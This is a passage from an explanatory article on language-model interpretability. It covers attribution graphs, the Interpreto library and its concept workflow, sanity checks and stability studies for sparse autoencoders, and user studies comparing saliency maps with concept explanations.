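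The researchers tested this in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features for naming a capital. They then ran a similar prompt about Oakland to find the "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

The change of answer is the strongest evidence because, as the researchers point out, their procedure doesn't guarantee it. The procedure does guarantee some of the effects on other features, because it holds earlier layers at fixed values. The researchers suppressed each feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which is a stronger intervention than an ordinary ablation. The test confirms that the "Texas" features can determine the answer, but not how much of the original "Austin" came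 from them and how much from the shortcut.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature in the model. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good one layer later but much worse over many layers, so a long chain in a graph needs more checking than a short one.

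Because the graph holds attention fixed, it also doesn't show why the model attended to a particular token. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but not to the repeated "Aunt" that probably led the model to attend to "Sally". Neuronpedia now supports graphs that the research group OpenMOSS developed for Qwen3-1.7B. These add interpretable attention features and list the pairs of features that directed attention to a token.

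## Software that runs the procedure on language models

Interpreto, the free Python library behind the "thrilled" example, combines these steps, so a user doesn't need a separate tool for each. It was first released in December 2025, and Poché and colleagues presented a revised version at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. The library works with text models in the format of Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models. Its developers have tested it on more than 15 designs, including BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen3.

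### What Interpreto offers

The attribution module has ten methods. Occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP and Sobol indices change the input and observe the output. The other six use gradients. Some use them directly, as integrated gradients does, and others combine gradients from many altered copies of the input. By default, the module scores whole words. Also by default, it explains logits instead of probabilities, because softmax makes each class's probability depend on the other classes' logits.

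It also includes the insertion and deletion tests for attributions. In a January 2026 article, Poché and colleagues write that a good attribution quickly restores the original prediction as the most important tokens are added back, which implies a large area under the insertion curve. But Poché's *Classification Demonstration* prints "lower is better" beside the insertion score. A user can check whether higher or lower is better by also scoring a random attribution, which should do worse.

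The concept module follows four steps. The package page for release 0.4.20, Interpreto's *Interpretability toolbox for LLMs*, lists these options:

| Step | Methods | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Split the model and collect activations | Any layer | None needed |
| Find concepts | Single neurons, k-means, PCA, SVD, ICA, NMF, Semi-NMF, Convex NMF, and four kinds of SAE (original, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU) | Reconstruction error, FID, sparsity, stability |
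| Label concepts | Tokens, words, sentences or whole texts that activate a concept most; labels from a language model | None yet |
| Measure importance | Gradients, with or without multiplying by the codes | None yet |

Semi-NMF keeps the codes non-negative but allows negative numbers in the dictionary, so it works on transformer layers that ordinary NMF can't handle. Convex NMF builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations. The FID metric compares the distribution of rebuilt activations with that of the real ones. The ConSim metric measures whether the whole explanation helps a language model predict the explained model's outputs.

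The library has no supervised concept methods yet. Poché and colleagues plan to add CAVs, probes, and detection and fuzzing scores for labels. They also plan to connect the two modules so that a user could trace a concept back to the words that activated it, as COCKATIEL does. They may support vision transformers later, but they don't intend to cover circuits or trace behaviour back to training examples.

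Code from older examples may need changes. According to the current documentation, calling the "interpret" function on a fitted dictionary only raises an error, and users create a separate labelling object instead. The download-tracking site pepy.tech lists a development version numbered 0.5.0.

### Three minutes with Qwen3-0.6B

The published example for text generation applies the first three steps to Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. It runs in under three minutes on an RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card with 10 gigabytes of memory.

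1. A wrapper splits the model at its sixth layer and runs 100 texts from AG News, a collection of short news items. It keeps one activation per token. According to Interpreto's *ModelWithSplitPoints* page, the wrapper builds on nnsight, a library for reading and changing a model's activations.
2. Semi-NMF finds 20 concepts in these activations.
3. The software sends GPT-4.1 nano the tokens that activated each concept most, with some context, and asks for a short label.

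The example leaves out the fourth step because Poché and colleagues consider importance scores less informative for a global analysis of a text generator. Someone explaining a particular output token would still need them.

Several of the first ten labels are near-synonyms for "names". Among the others, "Quantification or comparison markers" is fairly good, because a reader can predict that it covers "more than" and not "Paris". "Market Focus" is harder to use because it could refer to the word "market", to company names, or to anything in a financial story, and a reader would expect different activations for each. "Acronym Prefixes" is narrower, but it probably overlaps with another label on the list, "Abbreviation Markers".

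The January article repeats the example with a different prompt and prints all 20 labels. Some are more specific, but two concepts have the same label, "Country or region names". This is likely because the example uses too few texts and too few concepts. According to comments in the article's code, users should include as many texts as they can, and generative models usually need many more than 20 concepts. The layer may also matter. The example uses the sixth layer, described in a comment as the last, but Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, so these concepts come from early in the network, where features are often tied to particular tokens.

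An early layer can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Generation Demonstration*, Poché fitted 20 concepts at the ninth of GPT-2's 12 layers, using 1,000 short posts about emotions. Nine of the labels refer to single characters or the word "I", and "Single-letter dominance" appears twice. Posts of this kind tend to begin with "i feel", so many of the 20 concepts may represent one very common token.

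The example is a good way to check that the software works, but it explains little about Qwen. Each run is short, so the example is also useful for practising changing one setting at a time. If the duplicate labels become distinct with 5,000 texts and 200 concepts, the small dictionary or the small sample caused the duplication.

### Reading the importance scores

According to Interpreto's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* page, the library by default calculates importance by multiplying each code by its gradient, then rescaling the results so that their absolute values add up to 1 for each text and class. In the two-number classifier, contributions of 2.0 and 0.8 to the joy logit become 0.71 and 0.29. With the plain axes as the dictionary, 4.4 and −1.6 become 0.73 and −0.27.

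The example notebooks then drop the minus signs before averaging over texts. The second concept would therefore have an importance of 0.27 for joy, with nothing to show that it counts against joy.

Averaging absolute importance scores probably explains an odd result in Poché's *Classification Concept-based Explanation Tutorial*, which fitted 50 ICA concepts to a classifier that sorts news into four classes. One concept, whose top words were "phelps", "200-meter", "batter", "inning" and "homered", was the most important for both Sports (0.111) and Sci/Tech (0.057). Swimming and baseball presumably make the classifier *less* likely to choose Sci/Tech. Averaging the signed scores would confirm this, and only requires removing the absolute-value step from the code.

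The dictionary metrics also need care. For ICA, the sparsity ratio can't be the share of concepts active in a text, because ICA codes are almost never exactly zero. The tutorial reports a ratio of 0.02 with 50 concepts and the emotion notebook reports 0.05 with 20, which under that reading would both mean exactly one active concept per text. Poché also warns that a reconstruction error or FID score is useless alone and should only be used to compare dictionaries fitted in similar conditions, such as the same model, layer and data.

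### Fear, sadness and a class index

Poché and colleagues describe an illustrative scenario, not a documented case, in which a user debugs an emotion classifier whose data sources numbered the classes differently. The user first runs Kernel SHAP, and the highlighted words look plausible even though several predictions are wrong. The user then fits a Semi-NMF dictionary for each class. The concepts' importance scores suggest that the model doesn't separate fear from sadness well, and further checks reveal the inconsistent numbering.

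The account makes sense if the inconsistent class numbers were in the training data. In the dataset used for the notebook, sadness is class 0 and fear is class 4. If a second source swapped the two, the model would learn from some fearful texts labelled as sad and would confuse the classes. Word scores could still look reasonable, because "terrified" is relevant to the prediction either way.

However, if the mistake affected only the test labels, the model's concepts would be normal and inspecting them wouldn't help. A table of predicted against recorded classes for each data source should expose both kinds of mistake, and takes less work than fitting concepts. The scenario illustrates a case where attribution isn't enough, but it is weak evidence that this bug requires a concept method. A single dictionary for all the classes would also be better than one per class, since the user wants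 to compare fear with sadness.

The published results for an emotion classifier don't show the problem. In Poché's notebook, which uses one dictionary of 20 concepts for all six emotions, fear shares one of its five most important concepts with sadness and two with joy. The top words are also hard to interpret. For the most important sadness concept, they are "feel", "feeling", "want", "it" and "how".

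The way the notebook finds these words may be partly responsible. It uses the activation of the classification token, which covers the whole text, so it can't look up which word activated a concept. Instead, it runs the classifier on each word alone, as if the word were a complete post. It also ignores words that occur fewer than 20 times in the 1,000 posts, which would exclude many of the more informative ones, such as "thrilled" or "furious". The news tutorial required only two occurrences, and some of its word lists were much clearer.

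The notebook then fits a separate dictionary for each class and uses GPT-4.1 nano to generate labels. One label for sadness, "Confessions of social and personal inadequacy", is specific enough to test, but one for fear, "Expressive emotional states", would fit almost any post in the dataset.

The news tutorial also contains a class-index mistake. To explain a text, its code takes importance scores from the dictionary for the predicted class but labels from the last class it processed, Sci/Tech. The output is correct for the example sentence, about bio-engineered running shoes, because the predicted class is Sci/Tech. For a story classified as Sports, the code would print Sci/Tech labels next to the scores of Sports concepts. Nothing in the output would reveal the mismatch, so anyone reusing the code should correct the label lookup first.

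To show that the library is useful in practice, Poché and colleagues cite a 2026 industrial case study on NOTAMs, the notices that warn pilots about hazards such as closed runways. Three of the study's four authors also worked on Interpreto, so it isn't independent evidence.

### Which library does what

Most other libraries specialise in one or two of the four steps. This table draws mainly on the comparison by Poché and colleagues:

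| Library | What it covers | What the user should know |
|---|---|---|
| nnsight | Splitting a model; reading and changing activations | Doesn't find or label concepts |
| TransformerLens | Same as nnsight | Uses its own versions of the models |
| Overcomplete | Finding concepts with classical methods or SAEs | Designed for vision; Interpreto applies it to text |
| SAELens | Finding concepts with SAEs | Doesn't label features |
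| Delphi | Labelling features and scoring the labels | Needs a trained dictionary |
| Neuronpedia | Browsing features and labels online; testing their effects | Doesn't train dictionaries |

TransformerLens reimplements each model, while nnsight runs the original Hugging Face code. This difference matters when an explanation has to describe one exact model, so anyone using a reimplementation should check that its outputs match the original's. Dumas's *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers* presents nnterp, which builds on nnsight and also keeps the original code. nnterp gives layers the same names across models, so code written for GPT-2 needs fewer changes to run on Llama.

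For a small classifier, Interpreto alone is enough. After trying input attribution, the user can collect classification-token activations from the last layer and fit ICA, which Poché recommends as a fast first choice. Poché warns that the concepts in a shared dictionary at this layer tend to correspond to the classes. If that happens, separate dictionaries can show more detail within each class. Calculating importance before labelling saves money, because only the top concepts then need labels. The library doesn't yet have a metric for these labels, so the user will have to test them on new texts independently.

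Someone studying an open model with existing SAEs can start on Neuronpedia, where features already have labels and example passages. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* page explains the SAE identifiers. For example, GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB is an SAE for layer 9 of the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, made by Joseph Bloom. To test features on their own texts, they can load the SAE with SAELens and use nnsight to collect and edit the model's activations. Delphi is worth adding if the labels are missing or look doubtful.

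Tens of thousands of features are difficult to browse. Marcílio-Jr and Eler built Concept Explorer to organise 36,864 features from an existing SAE for the language model SmolLM2. It converts each feature's label into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then places similar labels close together on a map. Users can start with broad groups and zoom in on smaller ones, which helps them find rare features they wouldn't have thought to search for. But the map depends entirely on the labels, including misleading ones about angle brackets. Marcílio-Jr and Eler planned to release the code after peer review.

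SAELens is a better starting point than Interpreto for training a new SAE on a language model. Delphi can then label the features, and SAEBench can compare the result with other SAEs. Interpreto can also train SAEs, but its training function requires all the activations at once. Fifty million activations from Qwen3-0.6B, each with 1,024 four-byte numbers, would take up about 205 gigabytes.

Interpreto is more convenient for a small experiment, provided the user checks the default settings. Its default loss is mean squared error, which has no sparsity penalty. That works for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but an SAE of the original design needs a loss with an L1 penalty.

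## Checking whether the features are real

An SAE can reconstruct activations closely and have clearly labelled features even if the language model doesn't use those features. Before relying on an SAE's dictionary, users can check whether it does better than a partly random one, whether retraining it gives the same features, and whether general features fire when they should. They can also check what the reconstruction leaves out and whether small changes to the input switch features on or off.

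SAEBench, the standard benchmark for SAEs, covers only part of this list. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes its eight measures. One tests reconstruction, another tests whether a label predicts when a feature fires, and a third, sparse probing, tests whether one or a few features can identify a concept. A fourth measures absorption, which leaves gaps in general features. The other four change or remove features and check whether the effect is limited to the intended target.

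| Check | What SAEBench measures |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a random baseline | Nothing directly; users have to train the baselines and score them |
| Same features after retraining | Nothing |
| Gaps in general features | Absorption |
| Contents of the reconstruction error | Only how much the error harms next-token prediction |
| Small changes to the input | Nothing |

### Dictionaries with random parts

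The true features of a language model are unknown, but researchers can make artificial data with features they have chosen. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers generated activations with 100 entries from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 features and an L0 of 20. The random directions have a spark of 101, well over twice the number active, so each activation had only one correct sparse code.

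When all the true features were equally common, a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. A feature counted as found if some dictionary direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. A BatchTopK SAE found 3 of the 3,200 features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also found almost none, although all three explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features while the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

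Those percentages count a very rare feature as much as a common one. In the experiment, the most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% make up almost 99%. The SAEs therefore missed less of the data than the percentages suggest, but someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour would need the features they missed.

For real activations, the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions:

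- In the Frozen Decoder version, the dictionary directions are random and never change, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder version, each dictionary direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- In the Frozen Encoder version, the directions that detect features are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the dictionary.

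These are the average scores over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160:

| | Variance explained | Sparse probing with one feature | Targeted editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's conclusion that its baselines match fully trained SAEs relies on choosing the best baseline for each measure. The scores of 0.79 for reconstruction and 0.73 for editing come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, as does the high label score mentioned earlier for partly random SAEs, but the 0.69 for probing comes from the Frozen Decoder. "Match" is also too strong, because across several models and layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30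 for editing.

The Soft-Frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training could therefore move these directions a long way towards real features, and the encoder could learn when each feature should fire. The Frozen Encoder is a stricter test of label scores because these scores depend on when a feature fires. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

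RAVEL, the editing test, has a different weakness. For example, a test might change features so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the first fact and at preserving the second, so an edit that did nothing should score about 0.5. At the other two sites tested, in Gemma and Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. These scores are similar because none of the SAEs could edit much there.

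The experiment still shows that a good label score or probing score is weak evidence by itself. Among 73,728 features, one will often correlate with a given concept by chance. The paper recommends training all three baselines on the same data as any new SAE and comparing each measure separately. Each run took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, which is practical for someone already training an SAE.

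Single neurons are an easier baseline to beat. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that SAE features separated concepts better than the original neurons in two language models. That supports using SAE features instead of neurons to interpret a model, but it doesn't show that those features are the model's own.

### Features of an untrained model

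A second kind of baseline randomises the language model and trains the SAE normally, much as Adebayo and colleagues randomised models to test saliency maps. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers of similar size, in another they randomised everything except the trained embeddings, and in a third they used the models as they were before training. As a control, they fed a trained model new random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same token gave the model a different input each time it appeared.

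They had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE and used fuzzing to score the labels. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, however, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had likewise been able to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one by their label scores.

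A random network can produce features that are easy to label because text is already sparse. Any given word is absent from most sentences, and a random network largely preserves the information about which word is present. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. Features in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those in randomised models responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer.

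This gives users a simple way to check a feature. A random network might well have produced a feature labelled "legal obligations" that fires only on "shall". If the feature also fires on "must" and "is required to", but not on "shall we dance", the model has probably learned something about meaning.

### Training the same dictionary twice

Several dictionaries can fit the same activations, as the two-number classifier showed, so a second training run may find different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often this happens. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, differed.

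Features have no fixed order, so the researchers paired each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

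SAEs from different runs shared fewer features when the dictionary was larger or more features could fire at once, and they shared more with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Many of the unshared features still had good labels. One detected abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with a detection score of 0.87, and had no close match in the other run. A user of the other SAE might have concluded that the model had no such feature.

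To study what kind of feature fails to reappear, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but most features appeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The 75% isn't comparable with the 42% above because the model, dictionary size and matching rule were all different.

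The unstable features mattered less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones did less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Their labels also tended to describe spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% of those for stable features.

As a group, however, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differed, so they aren't simply noise. Two runs can produce different pairs of axes for the same plane, and neither pair is the correct one. In that case, a claim about the whole group may be valid even when a claim about one feature isn't.

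More training data helps, but the usual scores don't show how much is needed. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that strictly matched the reference was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Yet at 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference and sparse probing was sometimes better. If training stopped when those scores levelled off, the features could still be far from what more data would produce.

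Researchers have proposed two main remedies. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, as in Convex NMF. A relaxed version allows small departures, which improves the reconstruction. For ordinary TopK SAEs on the image model DINOv2, the average similarity between matched directions from different runs was only about 0.5. Fel and colleagues report that their version is about as stable as the classical methods and reconstructs about as well as standard SAEs. They tested it on image models, so its benefit for text is less certain. As with k-means, a constraint can also make results repeatable without making them correct.

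Gerasimov and colleagues pool the features from several training runs, remove duplicates, and initialize a new SAE with those that reappear most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. This method requires several runs, but it also gives each feature a reappearance rate, which a user can report beside the feature's label.

### An "a" feature that misses "ab"

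A general feature may not fire in every case its label describes. In feature splitting, several specific features in a larger dictionary replace one general feature from a smaller one. In absorption, the general feature remains but stops firing in cases that a specific feature covers.

Sparsity explains why this happens. Suppose the activation for "about" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with a" and one for "starts with ab". Separate features for the two properties would both have to fire, with codes adding up to 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the activation just as well with one code of 1.41. Both a TopK limit and an L1 penalty therefore favour the combined feature, and the "a" feature is no longer needed to reconstruct "about".

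In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a real example from SAEs trained on gemini-embedding-2, a model that turns a whole text into one list of numbers. For each SAE, they found the feature that best detected words starting with "a". For each beginning, the table gives the share of words on which that feature fired.

| Features in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
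|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, the "a" feature misses about three quarters of the words that start with "ab". A separate "ab" feature catches 87% of them, and its direction includes part of the "a" direction, as in the calculation above. Someone who read only the strongest examples of the "a" feature would label it "words starting with a", but the feature staying off would not show that a word starts with another letter.

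A user can look for such gaps by listing the obvious subtypes of a concept and measuring how often the feature fires on each. SAEBench's absorption score is an average over known cases, so it can't show whether a particular feature has gaps. Training on more data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues often found less of it in SAEs trained on smaller samples.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

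The experiment with 3,200 known features suggests that concepts the dictionary hasn't found account for only part of the reconstruction error. The TopK SAE failed to explain 29% of the variance, even though the features it found probably accounted for almost 99% of feature occurrences. Most of that error must have come from inaccurate codes or slightly wrong directions for features it had found.

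The one-feature SAE in the training example had the same problem. Its dictionary contained both directions it needed, but it could use only one at a time. Allowing a second feature to fire would have fixed this, given suitable encoder directions, but adding a third direction to the dictionary might not have.

To test for a particular missing concept, a user can train one probe on the reconstruction errors and another on the reconstructions. If only the first can detect the concept in new examples, the dictionary has missed it. If both can, the dictionary contains the concept but its codes may be inaccurate. The user can also calculate how much the error contributes to the output being explained. If it contributes as much as the named features, the explanation is incomplete even if the labels are good.

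SAEBench's reconstruction score can't be used to answer either question because it is the loss-recovered measure described earlier, which has a weak baseline and doesn't show what is missing.

### Small changes to the input

A small change in the activation can change which features an SAE switches on, and so produce a large change in the explanation. The one-feature SAE represents (2.2, 1.15) as 2.24 units of (0.6, 0.8), but it represents (2.2, 1.05) as 2.2 units of (1, 0), so the two explanations have no feature in common. The classifier's joy logit rises only from 3.25 to 3.35, while the logit computed from the reconstruction rises from 0.90 to 4.40.

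Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how features respond when the same request is presented differently. They tested 27 published SAEs for eight language models on 1,000 prompts. Some changes added irrelevant text or reformatted the request, while others altered only punctuation or a word. They compared features at the same part of the request before and after each change.

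In all 27 SAEs, added context and new formats caused larger recurring changes than local edits did. The changes were also predictable. Features that had repeatedly moved in one direction moved the same way in 95% of new variants, compared with 76% for randomly chosen features from the same pool.

These shifts can affect decisions. Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers on SAE features from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to recognise unsafe prompts. For each prompt and type of change, they selected up to 20 features that kept shifting. These features accounted for 43% of the total effect of feature changes on the classifier's score in Gemma and 56% in Llama.

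The active features can change because of the SAE or because new context changes what the language model represents. To tell which, a user can also measure how far the original activation moved and whether the model's output changed. If both barely changed but the active features are different, the explanation is fragile. Before explaining a single prediction, it is reasonable to rephrase the input five or ten times and keep only the features that stay active.

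### The case for atomic features

The most substantial reply to these criticisms is the theory in which Peng and colleagues place their "a" example. They assume that the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, so every representation is a sum of at most K "atomic" features from a much larger set, each with a non-negative strength. They also assume that the features' directions differ enough for the strengths to be recovered from the sum.

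If all combinations of K atoms occur, no other dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer than K features at a time. A dictionary with fewer features in total would have to allow at least 2K at a time. Similarly, in a language with one word for "a tree beside a sidewalk", that word describes the scene efficiently, but describing a tree on its own takes a second word that removes the sidewalk.

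Real SAEs are probably smaller than the full set of atoms, so the main theorem concerns dictionaries that are too small. It guarantees that an SAE with m features recovers an atom if

frequency of the atom ≥ C × (total frequency of all atoms after the m most common)

where C is a constant. As m grows, the right-hand side shrinks and the SAE recovers more atoms, starting with the most common. Machine-checked versions of the proofs are available. However, the SAE's error must be within a fixed factor of the best possible, and it must allow the right number of active features.

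The guarantee is also weak. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only with the square root of m, the number of SAE features. For an SAE with 131,072 features, that is about 360 atoms, ignoring the constant factor. SAEs in the researchers' simulations recovered a much larger share.

The researchers tested the theory's three predictions on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. They trained the SAEs on about 90 million texts, using two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b.

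The first prediction is that many features of a small SAE reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs did, at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. The second is that SAEs trained on different collections of text share features. Between 26% and 59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for PCA. PCA is an easy baseline to beat here because its directions depend heavily on the data, and k-means would have been harder.

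The third prediction is that a large enough SAE should contain both general features and their subtypes. The researchers tested this with word beginnings, places and biological species. At every level, the average detection score was highest in the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 features. For places, they had to embed questions such as "what continent is [city] in", because no SAE could reliably detect the continent from the city's name alone.

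Larger SAEs also separated some mixed features. In an SAE with 4,096 features, one responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest SAE had separate features for these. According to the theory, the mixed feature is a "molecule", a combination of atoms that saves space in a small dictionary.

### How far this answers the criticisms

The theory answers the frozen baselines well, because directions that stay random won't match across independent runs. Even if two Soft-Frozen SAEs each moved a direction as far as possible towards the same true feature, the cosine between those directions would typically be only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the 0.7 threshold. Matching features therefore show that training has found something repeatable. They don't rule out the problem Heap and colleagues identified, because two SAEs could find the same simple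 token patterns in a random network.

On seed instability, the answer is only partial. Peng and colleagues repeated three of their Gemini runs with new seeds:

| Features in the SAE | Matched in the run with another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

Small SAEs were much more consistent than Paulo and Belrose's results might suggest, but agreement still fell sharply as the dictionary grew. The theory can explain this if the unmatched features represent rare atoms or mixtures. Common features were more likely to persist, as in the earlier studies of language models, and this supports the explanation. However, common features also get more training signal, so we would expect the same pattern even if there were no atoms.

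The theory accounts well for splitting and absorption. It predicts that a general feature lost in a medium-sized SAE should return in a larger one, as the "a" feature did. But when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use 128 active features, as many as the largest ones used, the feature was no longer missing. Such gaps may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active features, so raising that limit is worth trying before training a larger dictionary. This may have a drawback, since Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active features reduced agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds.

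In the tests on artificial data, the SAEs found the most common features first, which fits the theory. But when all 3,200 features were equally common and the dictionary was the right size, three of the four designs found almost none. This exposes the theory's main gap, which is that the theorem concerns dictionaries with nearly the lowest possible error, and ordinary training may not find one. Peng and colleagues used TopK, the design that did best in that test. Cui and colleagues propose changing the weights in the training loss to improve recovery.

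Results from embedding models may not hold for language models. An embedding summarises a whole text so that texts with related content can be compared, which probably favours broad, stable topics such as food or jazz. A language model's residual stream has a separate activation for every token. It also contains information about position, grammar and the next word, and sometimes the massive activations that distort SAE training. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the natural next test. The direct evidence from language models still includes the 30% overlap in Llama 3 8B.

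Repeating the three tests on a language model would require SAEs of many sizes, with several seeds and enough active features at each size. Published collections could provide some of these, but their seeds need checking first. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which could make features match more often than in independent runs. Gemma Scope 2 is a better place to start because it includes repeat runs.

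## Whether concept explanations help more than input attributions

A stable, accurately labelled feature may still not help the person reading the explanation. Researchers can test whether explanations help by showing people some of a model's predictions with explanations, then asking them to predict the model's outputs on new inputs. The explanations helped if these people do better than others who saw only the predictions. Researchers have mostly tested input attributions and concept explanations separately, so direct comparisons are scarce.

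### What people learn from saliency maps

Kim and colleagues also used their captioned pictures, on which they had tested TCAV, to test people. Fifty people each looked at one network's saliency maps alongside the pictures, four pictures at a time, then rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The maps came from integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of a picture.

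People answered correctly 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and they were about as likely to be highly confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one type of map led them to the right answer, the other type didn't.

This is a good reason to distrust those maps, but it doesn't show that people learn more from concepts, because nobody in the study saw a TCAV score. It also isn't strong evidence against attribution in general. The researchers found the right answer by testing the networks on pictures without captions, which amounts to occluding the whole caption, and a user could have done the same.

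Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people to test six attribution methods. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones. Some people saw saliency maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, since a map could reveal the answer even to someone who had learned nothing about the model. One control group saw no maps. Another saw maps that marked visually striking areas and did not depend on the model, to check whether any map at all would make people pay more attention.

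The real maps helped with two of the three tasks:

| Task | Accuracy in the last round without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf or husky, where the model relied on the background | 63% | 84% (Grad-CAM) |
| Leaves from two plant families that shape doesn't distinguish | 79% | 86% (SmoothGrad) |
| Kit fox or red fox, which the model often confused | 59% | No method helped significantly |

Colin and colleagues suggest that attributions show people where to look but not what to look for. The location was enough for the wolves and huskies, because the model was using the snow or grass. With the foxes, a map might highlight the ears of both animals without showing whether their shape, size or colour mattered. The researchers found some support for this explanation, as the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. A standard faithfulness score didn't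 predict which maps would be useful.

This account is plausible and fits the "thrilled" example, where a word's score can't distinguish happiness from intensity. But it rests on only three tasks, and the researchers didn't test whether naming a concept would have helped with the foxes. They also cite a study on synthetic data in which concept-based explanations did not help people find the properties that biased a model.

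### Testing concepts on people

The border experiment by Achtibat and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. People did better with concept relevance maps than with two attribution methods. But those maps show both what a concept is and where it is, so the result supports combining the two kinds of explanation. The user study by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also supports combining them. Elisha and colleagues compared concept methods only with each other.

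In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people to predict the outputs of text classifiers for beer reviews and news stories. They compared four concept methods. Their own, ECO-Concept, is a classifier that learns its concepts during training, with feedback from a language model on how clear the concepts are. Two of the others are Concept-SHAP, which looks for a complete set of concepts in a trained model, and ProtoTEx, which compares texts with learned prototypes.

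| Explanation | Beer reviews | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| Concept-SHAP | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
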